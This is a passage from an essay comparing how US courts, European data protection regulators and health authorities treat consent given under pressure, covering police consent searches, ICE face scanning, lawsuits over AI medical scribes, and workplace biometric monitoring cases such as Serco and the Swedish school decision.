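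Self-censorship is another sign that a patient minds the recording, since someone who didn't mind would have no reason to leave out their drinking or their sex life. The New York answers on this were predictions too, but seven of the 17 Toronto doctors believed that the scribe affected what some patients were willing to disclose, even after those patients had agreed to it. Any record the clinic keeps would count them as consenting, although they have in effect refused to tell the scribe some things, so the doctor doesn't hear them either.

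## Court cases over police requests and recorded medical visits

Clinics keep a record of a patient's consent partly in case the patient later disputes it. American judges have heard disputes about consent to police searches for decades, and patients have recently begun to sue over AI scribes. In both kinds of case, the judge reviews the request long afterwards and has to rely on what people said, signed or recorded at the time.

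### When a yes permits a search

US police can search a car, bag or phone without a warrant or any grounds for suspicion if the person in charge of it gives valid consent. Sommers and Bohns cite an estimate that consent accounts for over 90% of warrantless searches. Consent matters especially for phones, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search even the phone of someone they have arrested. They don't need one if the owner agrees to unlock the phone for them to search.

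The leading case is *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973). Late one night in 1970, an officer in Sunnyvale, California, stopped a car with a broken headlight and asked a passenger, Joe Alcala, whether he could search it. Nobody told Alcala, whose brother owned the car, that he could refuse. He said "Sure, go ahead" and helped by opening the boot. Police found stolen cheques under the back seat, and prosecutors used them to convict another passenger, Robert Bustamonte.

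A federal appeals court thought prosecutors had to show that Alcala knew he could refuse, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that consent must be voluntary and not "coerced, by explicit or implicit means", and that a judge should decide this from the "totality of the circumstances". Those include the officers' behaviour, the person's intelligence and schooling, and whether the person knew they could refuse. Because prosecutors don't have to prove that the person knew, officers don't have to give a warning like the one they give suspects before questioning them in custody. The majority considered such a warning impractical in a quick, informal encounter. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, couldn't see how people could give up a right without knowing they had it.

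The legal scholar Tracey Maclin, whom Sommers and Bohns cite, suspects the Court believes that a request to search already tells people they can refuse. Many students in the phone experiments didn't draw that conclusion from a similar request.

The Court is stricter about false claims of authority. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), officers told a suspect's grandmother that they had a warrant to search her house, and she let them in. The prosecution later relied on her consent instead of the warrant. The Court ruled that she had only submitted to a claim of lawful authority, which doesn't count as consent, and that prosecutors must prove consent was given freely.

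### What judges look at

In *United States v. Drayton* (2002), three plainclothes officers boarded a bus during a stop in Tallahassee, Florida. One knelt on the driver's seat facing the passengers, and another stood at the back. The third officer moved along the aisle, speaking quietly to people. He searched a passenger, Clifton Brown, felt packages taped to his thighs and arrested him. Then he asked Brown's companion, Christopher Drayton, "Mind if I check you?" Drayton lifted his hands a few inches off his legs, and the officer found cocaine on him too.

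The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Drayton had consented. The majority thought a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse, because the officer had been polite, hadn't shown a weapon and had left the aisle clear. This changed the emphasis of *Schneckloth*, which had required judges to consider the state of mind of the person who agreed. The hypothetical reasonable person has no particular history with the police and, unlike Drayton, hasn't just watched a friend being handcuffed.

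Lower courts also tend to focus on the officers. Sommers and Bohns describe several reviews of these courts' rulings, including Marcy Strauss's review of hundreds of cases and Brian Sutherland's review of about 28 months of federal trial court opinions. Both found that judges wrote a lot about police conduct and little about the person who agreed. In a 2018 Georgia case, the court found consent voluntary because the officer had used a casual tone, hadn't drawn his weapon and hadn't made any threats. Judges in other cases have given weight to a concealed gun, or to officers speaking in "conversational tones" in English and Spanish.

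There is a decent argument for judging consent by the officer's conduct. An officer can control his tone but can't know that a driver learned as a child to fear the police, so this test gives him a rule he can follow. A judge can also check his conduct against body-camera footage, while a defendant facing prison has a strong reason to exaggerate how frightened he was.

Politeness doesn't show whether a person was willing, and a judge reading a transcript is likely to underestimate how hard it was to refuse, as the people who only imagined the phone request did. Whether a higher court corrects a judge's mistake depends partly on where the case is heard. As of 2017, three federal appeals courts and at least twelve state supreme courts overturned a finding about voluntariness only if it was clearly wrong, while others considered the question afresh.

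Judges also see an unrepresentative sample of searches. People usually challenge a search to keep evidence out of a criminal trial. Most searches find nothing illegal, and a driver who reluctantly opened an empty boot has no evidence to exclude and little to gain from suing. So nearly all the people who tell a court they felt unable to refuse were found with something illegal, which is unlikely to help their credibility.

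### A request made through Google Translate

*United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018) concerned a search request made through Google Translate. In September 2017, a Kansas Highway Patrol trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, a visitor from Mexico who spoke little English, over a problem with his car's registration. The trooper asked for permission to search the car using the software's phrase "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which means roughly "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora appeared to agree, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of cocaine and methamphetamine.

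The federal trial judge, Carlos Murguia, kept the drugs out of evidence. He accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate for basic information, such as where a driver was going. But the prosecution had to show that Cruz-Zamora's consent was specific and freely and intelligently given, and a garbled question and an apparent yes weren't enough. The prosecution also argued that the trooper had relied on the software in good faith, which can sometimes make evidence from an illegal search admissible, but Murguia didn't think it was reasonable to rely on the software for consent.

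His ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it is persuasive in large part because the translation was so poor. A competent translator would have used *registrar*, the ordinary verb for searching a car. Translation software has improved a great deal since 2017, and an officer with a current AI model would probably get the right verb. In some ways the evidence would be better than with a bilingual officer, because the software could save the exact words in both languages.

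Murguia's ruling was about whether the driver understood the question, so a correct translation would remove his main objection. It wouldn't make refusing easier, though, because a driver who understands the question may still think he has to agree, and under *Schneckloth* the officer doesn't have to tell him he can refuse.

Translation software could also change the features of a request that judges rely on. "Mind if I check you?" is awkward to translate because a literal yes is a refusal. A translator has to choose between keeping the politeness and stating the request directly, and a direct version such as "I'm going to check you, all right?" is much closer to an order. An officer who doesn't speak the language can't tell which version the driver heard. To judge the officer's tone, a court would need the translated audio as well as the officer's own words.

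### When agents stop asking

With ICE's app, Mobile Fortify, it doesn't matter how an agent asks for consent. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which collects documents on US immigration policy, an internal privacy analysis from February 2025 describes how the app works. An agent photographs the person, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, a system built for border crossings. If there is no match, the agent can use the phone to take contactless fingerprints and compare them with the government's largest biometric database. Agents may use the app on someone they encounter or on that person's "associates".

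In the same analysis, the department acknowledges that people can't decline the scan. 404 Media's reporters obtained the document through a public records request and made the acknowledgement public in *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

The same kind of scan came with more protection at the border. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet* says that Customs and Border Protection limited how long it kept the pictures and let US citizens opt out if their documents could prove who they were. Illinois and Chicago argued in a lawsuit that the government abandoned those limits when it took the technology onto city streets.

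Illinois sued the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, in January 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls several policies unlawful, including a "Biometric Scanning Policy", roving patrols and arrests without warrants. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* summarises the legal claims, which weren't about consent, as violations of the states' constitutional powers, of the limits Congress has set on the agencies, and of the law on how agencies make policy.

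Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case on 30 November 2026. According to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026), she ruled that the state and city hadn't established standing, the right to bring the case. Many agents had left Illinois by the time the lawsuit was filed, so the state and city could only speculate about future harm. They have until 1 February to file again, and Ellis urged them to focus on policies that affect them directly and that agents are still enforcing. She wrote that she "does not condone" what the administration did, and according to Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head* (2026), her opinion gives Illinois what it needs to sue again. The dismissal did not settle whether the face scans were lawful.

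The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, and three US citizens filed another challenge in the federal court for southern California in July 2026, and their claims remain unproven. The citizens say that federal agents photographed, scanned or identified them while they were observing immigration operations. In the complaint, EPIC (2026) alleges that the department rescinded policies that had constrained this kind of surveillance, including a 2023 directive on facial recognition. According to EPIC's *DHS accused of tracking immigration observers and retaliating through Global Entry* (2026), the plaintiffs also accuse the department of retaliating through Global Entry, the programme that speeds approved travellers through border control.

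People who observed ICE in Maine have sued too. Court records from that case show how ICE's data on people can feed into border screening, according to Kimery (2026) in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. If so, someone an agent scans on a pavement might feel the effects months later at an airport without knowing the two are connected.

When an authority stops asking, some people lose a choice they would have used, as many Illinois drivers did. People also lose the notice that a question gives, since someone who sees an agent raise a phone may not realise the agent is searching a database. The effort of asking limits searches too. Fayetteville's officers gave up most of their consent searches after they had to get a signature, and face scans have no such limit.

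There is also a benefit when the government can't rely on consent, because it then has to defend the practice itself, including its legal powers, the accuracy of the software and the 15 years of storage. A ruling on any of those could protect everyone the agents scan, including people who would have said yes. A consent case, by contrast, is about one person's state of mind on one occasion, and the police can win it by pointing to a polite tone.

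Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after facial recognition software matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss his suit against the detective, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arresting someone based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion, and that the detective isn't immune from the suit at this stage. The case is about how reliable a match is and doesn't address Osorio's consent.

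So far, though, the gain is mostly potential. A person who regrets agreeing to a search can at least challenge that consent at trial, but the Illinois case ended without a ruling on whether scanning people without asking is lawful.

### What patients allege about AI scribes

Patients who sue over AI scribes usually complain that nobody asked for their consent. In roughly the past year, they have brought at least four class actions against healthcare providers that use software from the company Abridge. No jury has heard any of these cases, so the claims described below are allegations.

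The earliest is against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego. Jose Saucedo, who sued in November 2025, alleges that he learned from his medical notes that the clinic had recorded his appointment that July. The notes also said that he had been told about the recording and had consented, but he denies both. If he is right, the clinic's files showed consent from a patient whom nobody had asked, perhaps because a template or the software itself had supplied that statement.

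Another California suit, filed in federal court in 2026, names Sutter Health and MemorialCare Medical Foundation. The plaintiffs say that devices in examination rooms recorded their conversations and sent the audio to outside servers. *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform*, a summary by the law firm Feldesman, lists claims under California's laws on privacy, medical confidentiality and unfair competition, and under the federal Wiretap Act. The plaintiffs also allege that the providers used the software without setting up proper procedures for getting consent.

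A class action in Pennsylvania over Abridge's software involves Allegheny Health Network and its parent company, Highmark Health. The plaintiffs claim that healthcare providers who use the software break the state's wiretapping law, according to *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026).

The newest suit is against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that the lead plaintiff is a parent of two children who received care there, including mental health services. The parent says nobody told them the software was on. The suit also alleges that when the hospital did ask parents for consent, it sometimes didn't mention that Abridge would use the recordings to improve its products. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the hospital from using the tool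 and to award damages. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

A parent who knew about the recording but not about the product development had agreed to only part of what the hospital and the company allegedly did. Consent is further complicated when the patients are children, because the software records their conversation but a parent usually agrees to it.

### Who has to agree to a recording

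These suits depend heavily on state law. Under the federal Wiretap Act and the laws of most states, one participant in a conversation can legally record it without telling the others. A doctor is a participant, so her consent is enough to record a visit. About a dozen states, including California, Pennsylvania and Washington, require everyone in a private conversation to consent. Ohio requires only one person's consent.

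If a doctor in Pittsburgh and a doctor in Dayton both record visits with the same app without telling their patients, the Pittsburgh doctor may have broken the wiretapping law. The Dayton doctor probably hasn't, unless an exception applies, such as the federal one for recordings made in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Patients have relied on that exception in suits over tracking software on hospital websites. Plaintiffs in states that require only one party's consent therefore have more reason to emphasise what the vendor does with the audio. Patients in both cities have the same interest in being asked, but the law protects it very differently.

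The vendor's role can matter in all-party states too. California judges have disagreed about whether a company that processes conversations for a business is more like the business's own tape recorder or an outside eavesdropper. Some have asked whether the company could use the conversations for its own purposes. A vendor that trains its products on recordings looks more like an eavesdropper.

California lets people claim $5,000 for each violation of its recording law without proving a financial loss. A large clinic could record thousands of patients in a month, so the possible total gives it a strong reason to get patients to say yes and keep proof of it, but much less reason to find out whether they felt free to say no.

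Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent* quotes guidance with a sample script, in which the doctor says she "will be using a tool that records our conversation", gives her reasons and asks if that's okay. A patient who says yes has probably consented under any of these recording laws. But the doctor announces the plan before asking about it, and doesn't mention the vendor or what happens if the patient declines. The article also describes a better approach used by James Bigham, a family doctor in Madison, Wisconsin, who puts the recording device where the patient can see it and pauses it if someone doesn't want part of the conversation transcribed. A patient who can't face refusing outright might still be able to ask for a pause.

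Washington's law requires even less than the script does. Washington is an all-party consent state, and hospitals there must make a recording obvious, typically through written or spoken consent and a visible indicator, according to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station. But the statute treats a person as having consented if someone announces that the recording is about to start and the recording includes the announcement. A patient who hears it and keeps talking has legally consented. The rule is therefore opt-out in practice, although people commonly describe it as one of the strictest in the country.

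### Who can listen to it afterwards

A Washington trial court has also ruled that patients have no right to the audio of their visits. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, calls this one of the first such rulings in the country. The judge reasoned that exam-room audio serves an administrative purpose and is similar to a doctor's handwritten notes. Patients can see the finished medical record but can't insist on hearing the recording.

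Comparing the audio to a doctor's scribbles makes sense if the audio is only a step towards the note. Doctors have never had to hand over their scribbles, and a clinic that had to store every recording for patients would keep far more sensitive data for far longer, which many patients wouldn't want either. But a recording contains everything the patient said, not just what the doctor chose to write down, and it could show that the software had turned an "I do not" into an "I do".

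The recording could also show whether anyone asked for consent. Washington's statute requires the announcement to be on the recording, so the audio is the best evidence that the patient consented, and after this ruling it stays with the clinic. A patient in Saucedo's position would want it to challenge a note saying he had agreed. Once he had sued, he could demand it during the normal exchange of evidence, if the clinic or its vendor still had it. But most vendors delete recordings after a set period, and a patient may not read the note until after that.

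### How XY would fare in court

XY, the patient who declined the scribe at home and gave in at the clinic, would probably lose under every rule described here. XY knew about the recording, so it was not secret, and XY agreed aloud when the doctor asked, which satisfies even an all-party consent law. A court that borrowed the test for police searches would find that the doctor asked pleasantly and made no threat, and that XY had read on the form that refusing was allowed, which was more warning than Joe Alcala had.

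Courts sometimes decide whether a person was free to refuse, but they usually need a definite fact, such as a drawn gun or a false claim about a warrant. XY might have a case if the clinic had broken its written promise that refusing wouldn't affect care. To prove that, XY would have had to refuse and then receive worse care. Patients who give in never find out how the clinic would have treated them if they had refused, so they have no evidence to give a judge.

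The lawsuits over AI scribes could still do a lot of good. If the plaintiffs win, hospitals that now record patients without asking will have to ask first, and perhaps tell them about product development. The easiest way to comply would be to add a line to the intake form and a sentence to the doctor's script. Those changes would help a patient like Saucedo but add little for one like XY, whose clinic already had the form and whose doctor already asked.

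## Why European regulators rarely accept a worker's consent

XY would have a better chance with a European data protection regulator. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018 and which the UK kept in its own version, requires an organisation that relies on consent to prove that the consent was valid. The clinic would have to show that XY could have refused and still had an ordinary visit, so XY wouldn't need to show how it treats people who refuse. Regulators have applied this rule most strictly to employers, who can seldom satisfy it.

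### What "freely given" means

Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data under the GDPR, and it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that consent isn't free if the person has no real choice, feels compelled to agree, or would suffer for refusing. An organisation also can't usually make a service conditional on consent to the use of data that the service doesn't need. The guidelines give the example of a photo-editing app that won't work unless users share their location for advertising.

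Recital 43, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the regulation, says consent should not count "in a specific case where there is a clear imbalance" between the two sides. It gives public authorities as the main example and doesn't mention employers. The EDPB adds employers because a worker is unlikely to be able to refuse "without experiencing the fear or real risk of detrimental effects". Because it includes fear, this test is broader than Dougherty's Complaint Principle, which depends on whether anyone actually penalises refusal. A worker who feared punishment may not have consented freely, even if her employer would never have punished her.

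This view is older than the GDPR. Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work, from the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, says that employees can give free consent only when accepting or refusing has no consequences at all. Read literally, that excludes rewards as well as punishments, so consent would not be free if the employer offered a bonus for wearing a tracker. The EDPB's later wording mentions only adverse consequences.

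The guidelines do include one case where an employee's consent is valid. A film crew is coming to an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who minds gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends. The employer can easily accommodate a refusal, and refusing reveals little about the employee except that she doesn't like being filmed. Refusing to let the employer track your work is much more awkward, since the employer may wonder what you have to hide.

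The rule has barely changed since. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short summary for organisations, still uses employer and employee as its example of an imbalance. Law firms, including Baker McKenzie in *Data Processing in the Employment Context*, describe employee consent as possible but hard to establish. An employer can also get into trouble merely for asking. Blake Morgan's *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent* describes how the Greek authority fined the accounting firm PwC in 2019 for relying on its staff's consent where consent wasn't appropriate. The firm had other grounds for using the data and would have used it even if staff had refused.

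### Twenty-two pupils in Skellefteå

The best-known decision about imbalance of power concerns pupils, who depend on their school much as workers depend on an employer. An upper secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, used facial recognition for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils. A camera filmed them as they entered the classroom, and software compared the images with stored photographs. The school board said that taking attendance the usual way used ten minutes of every lesson, and that the cameras could save the school 17,280 hours a year.

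The board had taken more care over consent than most of the organisations in the earlier sections. According to the Swedish regulator's full decision, Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), the board had told guardians what the project was for and obtained their explicit approval. Pupils who didn't want to take part could have their attendance recorded the old way, and anyone could withdraw later. The board kept the pictures on an offline computer in a locked cupboard.

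The regulator still held the consent invalid. It reasoned that pupils depend on the school for their grades, student aid and chances of further study or work, and that taking attendance is a form of control the school imposes on them. It accepted that consent might be suitable for school photographs, where much less is at stake for the pupil.

Datainspektionen inferred the lack of freedom from the relationship, without reporting that any family had felt pressured or that any pupil had suffered for refusing. That inference is open to criticism, because Recital 43 refers to the circumstances of the specific situation, and here the alternative was an ordinary roll call, which Olsaretti would surely call acceptable. But a pupil who alone declines the attendance camera might seem to be planning to miss lessons, and in Sweden unexplained absence can affect student aid. The decision doesn't discuss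 that possibility, but it would be a reason to treat attendance differently from a class photograph.

The pilot would have been unlawful even with valid consent. The regulator found facial recognition disproportionate because the school could take attendance in less intrusive ways, and the EDPB says consent can't excuse collecting data that isn't needed. So the decision doesn't establish how a regulator would treat an optional, proportionate scheme.

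The consent also seems to have made the board less careful. In its assessment, the board cited the guardians' approval, along with the security measures and its reading of the law, as reasons the sensitive data needed no special risk assessment. The regulator held that the board should have carried out a full impact assessment and consulted the regulator before starting, and that the GDPR has no exemption for pilots.

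The fine was 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, out of a possible 10 million kronor. It was the Swedish authority's first fine under the GDPR, according to IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). The regulator counted the small number of pupils and the short trial in the board's favour, but added a warning because the board was thinking of using the system again. MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021) reported that the school appealed and lost.

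### Clocking in at Serco

Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres in the UK, began using facial recognition in May 2017 to record when staff arrived and left. Two of its sites also used fingerprint scanning. In February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024) ordered the company to stop. It issued nine notices, to Serco Leisure, Serco Jersey and seven community trusts that the company works with. The notices carried no fine, but gave the organisations three months to end the scans at 38 sites and destroy the data, except any the law required them to keep.

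Unlike the Swedish school, Serco hadn't asked for consent, so it couldn't lose its case on that point. Its lawyers would have known how weak consent is as a legal basis at work. The company relied instead on its employment contracts and legitimate interests, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO’s Serco enforcement for biometric data use*. Serco argued that it needed accurate records of hours to pay people properly, and that staff had made mistakes on paper sheets and misused ID cards.

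The ICO accepted that an employer needs to record attendance, but not that it needs to scan faces to do so. Serco hadn't shown that cheating was widespread or explained why it couldn't instead discipline the people who cheated. According to DLA Piper, another law firm, the notice covers 2,283 affected people. All of them had to submit to the scans because a minority had abused the older systems.

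Under Serco's operating procedure, the scans were compulsory and staff who refused could face disciplinary action. When one employee complained, Serco didn't mention any alternative. Data protection law gives people a right to object when an organisation relies on its legitimate interests to process their data, but Serco hadn't explained how to use it. The ICO added that staff might not have felt able to object even if they had known how. An imbalance of power can therefore undermine objections as easily as it undermines consent, which is a problem for any system that replaces consent with a right to object.

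Serco said in National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff* that it had consulted staff beforehand, that they had received the system well, and that outside lawyers had told it the scans were legal. Staff may have liked clocking in without a card, but their cooperation is very weak evidence that they did, because they could be disciplined for refusing. Their positive response to a consultation run by their employer isn't much better evidence.

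### The employer's reasons

Without consent, an employer needs another legal basis. It can use some data because tax law requires it, and other data because it can't pay people without it. For monitoring, though, it usually has to rely on its legitimate interests. The Article 29 Working Party says the purpose must be legitimate, the technology must be necessary for it, and the employer must choose the least intrusive method that works. The employer must then balance its interest against the workers' rights and limit the monitoring, for instance by keeping it out of break rooms or by sampling instead of recording continuously.

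The Working Party's examples show how demanding this is. An employer may log who enters a server room holding customer data, but may not reuse the log to judge performance. A transport company may not film its drivers in their cabs to improve their driving, because emergency braking systems and similar equipment could prevent accidents with less intrusion. An employer worried about people working from home is very unlikely to be allowed to record their keystrokes and webcams. If staff waste time on certain websites, the employer should block the sites instead of monitoring what everyone reads.

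None of these answers depends on whether the workers mind. A driver who would happily accept the camera gets the same protection as one who hates it or one who would have agreed out of fear. By contrast, judges in the American search cases usually looked at how an officer had asked, and had no reason to consider whether the search was worth doing.

When monitoring is likely to create a high risk for workers, the employer must also write an impact assessment before the monitoring starts, and consult the regulator if it can't reduce the risk enough. This makes the employer consider the risk early, but it is judging its own plan. Serco had written both an impact assessment and a legitimate interests assessment, and it went ahead with the scans.

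The Working Party told employers to refrain from using facial recognition in video monitoring, with only fringe exceptions, and the EU's AI Act has banned most systems that infer emotions at work. The Act also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system at work. High-risk systems include many of those used to hire people, allocate tasks or evaluate performance. This duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

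In Spain, Royal Decree 723/2026 requires employers to tell staff about the algorithms they use, and employers have 30 working days to answer requests from existing workers, according to Rijo (2026) in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*. A worker who learns that software scores her shifts can dispute the score or ask her union for help. But she can't turn the software off, so she is informed but has no say, like some of the union members Hertel-Fernandez surveyed.

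### Whether a works council can agree for everyone

Workers who can't safely refuse on their own may be able to do so as a group. In many European countries, employees elect a works council to represent them to management. A German employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors behaviour or performance, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Article 88 of the GDPR lets national laws and collective agreements set more specific rules for handling workers' data.

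A works council's agreement avoids several problems with individual consent. Council members have legal protection against dismissal, can get expert advice, and negotiate over weeks instead of answering on the spot. The council can refuse on behalf of a worker who would be embarrassed to refuse her manager, and the manager never learns what she thought. It can also bargain over how the employer uses the data, whereas an individual can usually only accept or decline.

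German labour courts used to give employers and works councils some leeway to depart from the GDPR's requirements, according to CMS's *European Court of Justice*. The EU's highest court ended that leeway in *MK v K GmbH* (2024). The case involved Workday, a cloud system for personnel records. The company and its works council had made a temporary agreement about which data could go into the system. The company put in more than the agreement allowed, including the salary and tax details of an employee, who sued.

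The court held that a works agreement must satisfy the GDPR's general rules as well as the special ones for employment. *Balancing Employment and Data Protection*, an academic article on the case, includes among the general rules the principles in Article 5, the need for a legal basis in Article 6, and the restrictions on sensitive data in Article 9. Judges can review all of this in full, including any discretion the employer and council exercise (LexBlog). Even if Serco had negotiated its face scans with a works council in an EU country, the agreement wouldn't have made them necessary for recording hours.

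The case returned to Germany's Federal Labour Court, which awarded the employee €200 in 2025 for losing control of his data. Many lawyers had hoped the court would explain what a lawful agreement has to contain, but it didn't because the employee had narrowed his claim during the hearing, as Bird & Bird's *Germany* reports. Workday figured in this case as a personnel database, not an AI system, so the ruling does not directly cover software that scores or predicts. It would still apply to an agreement about such software, since the GDPR covers any use of personal data.

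Some of the defect in individual consent carries over to collective agreement. A works council may accept monitoring to save jobs, and its members have to keep working with the same managers next year. A majority can also agree to something that matters far more to one colleague than to the rest. For instance, a worker who is hiding an illness has reason to object to a wearable sensor, but she can't explain why to the council without revealing the illness.

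A works agreement also differs from consent in a more fundamental way. A person who consents gives up a claim of her own, and nobody elects a council to give up such claims for other people. The *MK* ruling fits this, because it treats the agreement as a set of rules that must themselves be lawful. A works agreement is better seen as a good way to make decisions about a workplace, with the courts giving the minority some protection. It's much better than collecting thousands of signatures from frightened workers, but workers who didn't want the system haven't consented to it.

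### Signing as a condition of the job

An American employer can usually do what Serco did and ask workers for a signature as well. Most US workers are employed at will, so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason, and they often have to accept the company's monitoring policy before starting work. No general federal law requires an employer to show that the monitoring is necessary.

A few US states require notice of monitoring. New York employers who monitor email, phone calls or internet use must tell new employees in writing and get them to acknowledge it. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. These laws address the first of the three faults, lack of knowledge, but they don't give workers a way to refuse, because an acknowledgement only confirms that the worker has received the notice.

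Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to obtain a written release before it collects someone's fingerprints or face geometry. In employment, the Act's definition of a release includes one that an employee signs as a condition of employment. Under the GDPR, that condition would be a reason to treat the consent as invalid.

The two systems also punish different things. An Illinois employee can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. A company that scanned 2,283 people without releases, the number Serco scanned, could owe more than $2 million. If it had collected signed releases first, it would probably owe nothing under the consent rule, however the staff felt about signing. Serco paid no fine, but it had to stop the scanning.

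Wertheimer's moral baseline helps explain the gap. If a worker has no right to an unmonitored job, "accept the scanner or work elsewhere" is an ordinary condition of a contract, and many American employers would describe it that way. The GDPR raises the baseline by giving her a right not to face disproportionate monitoring, so the same words become a threat to take away something she is owed. Neither system's laws can settle the moral question of whether she *ought* to have that right. Her alternatives also matter on Wertheimer's account, since a software engineer with three other offers may have a reasonable choice where a cleaner with rent due doesn't.

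### The worker's lost veto

An obvious objection to the European approach is that it takes power away from workers in order to protect them. If monitoring requires consent, each worker can, in principle, stop it by refusing. If the employer relies on legitimate interests instead, it decides first and the worker has to object afterwards. A worker brave enough to refuse loses her best argument, that she did not consent. Workers who would have liked a face scanner also lose out, because the regulator won't treat their consent as sufficient.

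Part of the reply is that few workers had a veto they could use. Serco's staff faced discipline for refusing, and in the phone experiments most people gave in to a stranger who had no power to discipline them. A consent rule would mainly have let Serco collect 2,283 signatures to show the regulator. The rule the ICO applied required the company to justify the scans. When its reasons weren't good enough, the scans stopped for everyone, including people who would have signed.

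Regulators can also preserve the right to refuse when they drop consent as the legal basis. Under the Working Party's advice on company vehicles, an employer needs a legitimate reason to track a van, and staff who may also use it privately should be able to switch the tracking off for something like a visit to the doctor. DLA Piper likewise advises employers who want biometric clocking to justify it, provide another way to clock in, and make sure that people really use the alternative. Requiring a justification and allowing refusal seems clearly better than either rule alone, provided the employer can't treat a worker's choice of the other method as a sign of disloyalty.

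The reply is weaker where nobody enforces the rules. A worker who dares to use a veto can do so on the day the scanner arrives, but a necessity test protects her only if her employer applies it honestly or a regulator steps in. The Swedish authority learned about the school's pilot from the news. Serco had used its scanners for nearly seven years when the ICO ordered it to remove them, and the company complained that the regulator had known about them for some of that time.

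## What it takes to make refusal free

A driver can refuse tracking in a company van because someone installed a switch that turns the tracker off, whereas a patient who may refuse an AI scribe often has only the clinic's promise, which a doctor or assistant has to do extra work to keep.

In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents relevant to AI scribes, from health departments, privacy commissioners, medical regulators and similar bodies. Only 13 deal with scribes directly. The rest cover related topics such as medical devices and data protection.

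Most of the documents on AI scribes require clinics to tell patients about the software, but they differ widely on whether clinics must ask for consent. Several promise a lot to patients who refuse. Ontario's privacy commissioner expects them to get the "same or similar level of care", and Manitoba lets patients change or withdraw their consent over time. But Atiku found few documents that specify who then writes the notes, whether the appointment gets longer, or how much refusals would reduce the promised time savings. Saskatchewan comes closest, with a privacy commissioner's checklist that has clinics check whether staff are available to take notes by hand. Atiku concludes that a patient's choice is meaningful only where the organisation has assigned someone to take those notes.

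Atiku coded the documents alone, so the results may reflect one person's judgement. However, Atiku went back to the sources and discarded 344 of the 714 initial codings because they didn't hold up. The search also excluded professional associations such as the British Medical Association, whose advice may well be more practical. The study covers what officials wrote, so clinics may be handling refusals better or worse than the documents suggest.

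### Telling patients and asking them

Clinics in England don't have to ask patients before using an AI scribe. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff to inform patients about the scribe at the start of each session, and it treats patients who don't object as having given implied consent. This guidance is newer than the NHS England document that Atiku analysed, and Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) highlighted as a key message that explicit consent isn't needed. If a patient objects, the clinician can't use the tool, but the patient has to raise the objection unprompted. In the sample wording for staff, the clinician says she "will be using" a scribe, without asking a question or mentioning that the patient can object.

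The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) lets clinics disclose their use of an AI scribe on a poster, on a registration form or during booking, and leaves the form of consent largely to each organisation. Clinicians should still discuss the scribe at the start of the visit and give the patient enough time to decide. The commission also wants organisations to handle refusals consistently, so that the result doesn't depend on which doctor a patient sees.

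Australian clinics have interpreted their freedom in very different ways. *Off the Record*, a report by the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, describes a waiting-room poster with the words "by reading this, you understand that your consent is being given". A Melbourne psychiatrist told new patients who didn't want AI used to get a referral to somebody else, so *No Scribe, No Care* is a real case. The group collected these examples to argue for tighter regulation, so they don't show how common such clinics are. But the health department has noted "significant variation" in how clinics get consent, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety*.

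Staff in the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island do ask patients for consent, using *AI Scribe*, a script from the provincial health authority, Health PEI. They ask whether the patient has had a chance to read the privacy notice and ask about it, whether they agree to the scribe, and whether they understand that their consent continues until they take it back. Staff then promise that saying no won't affect the patient's care.

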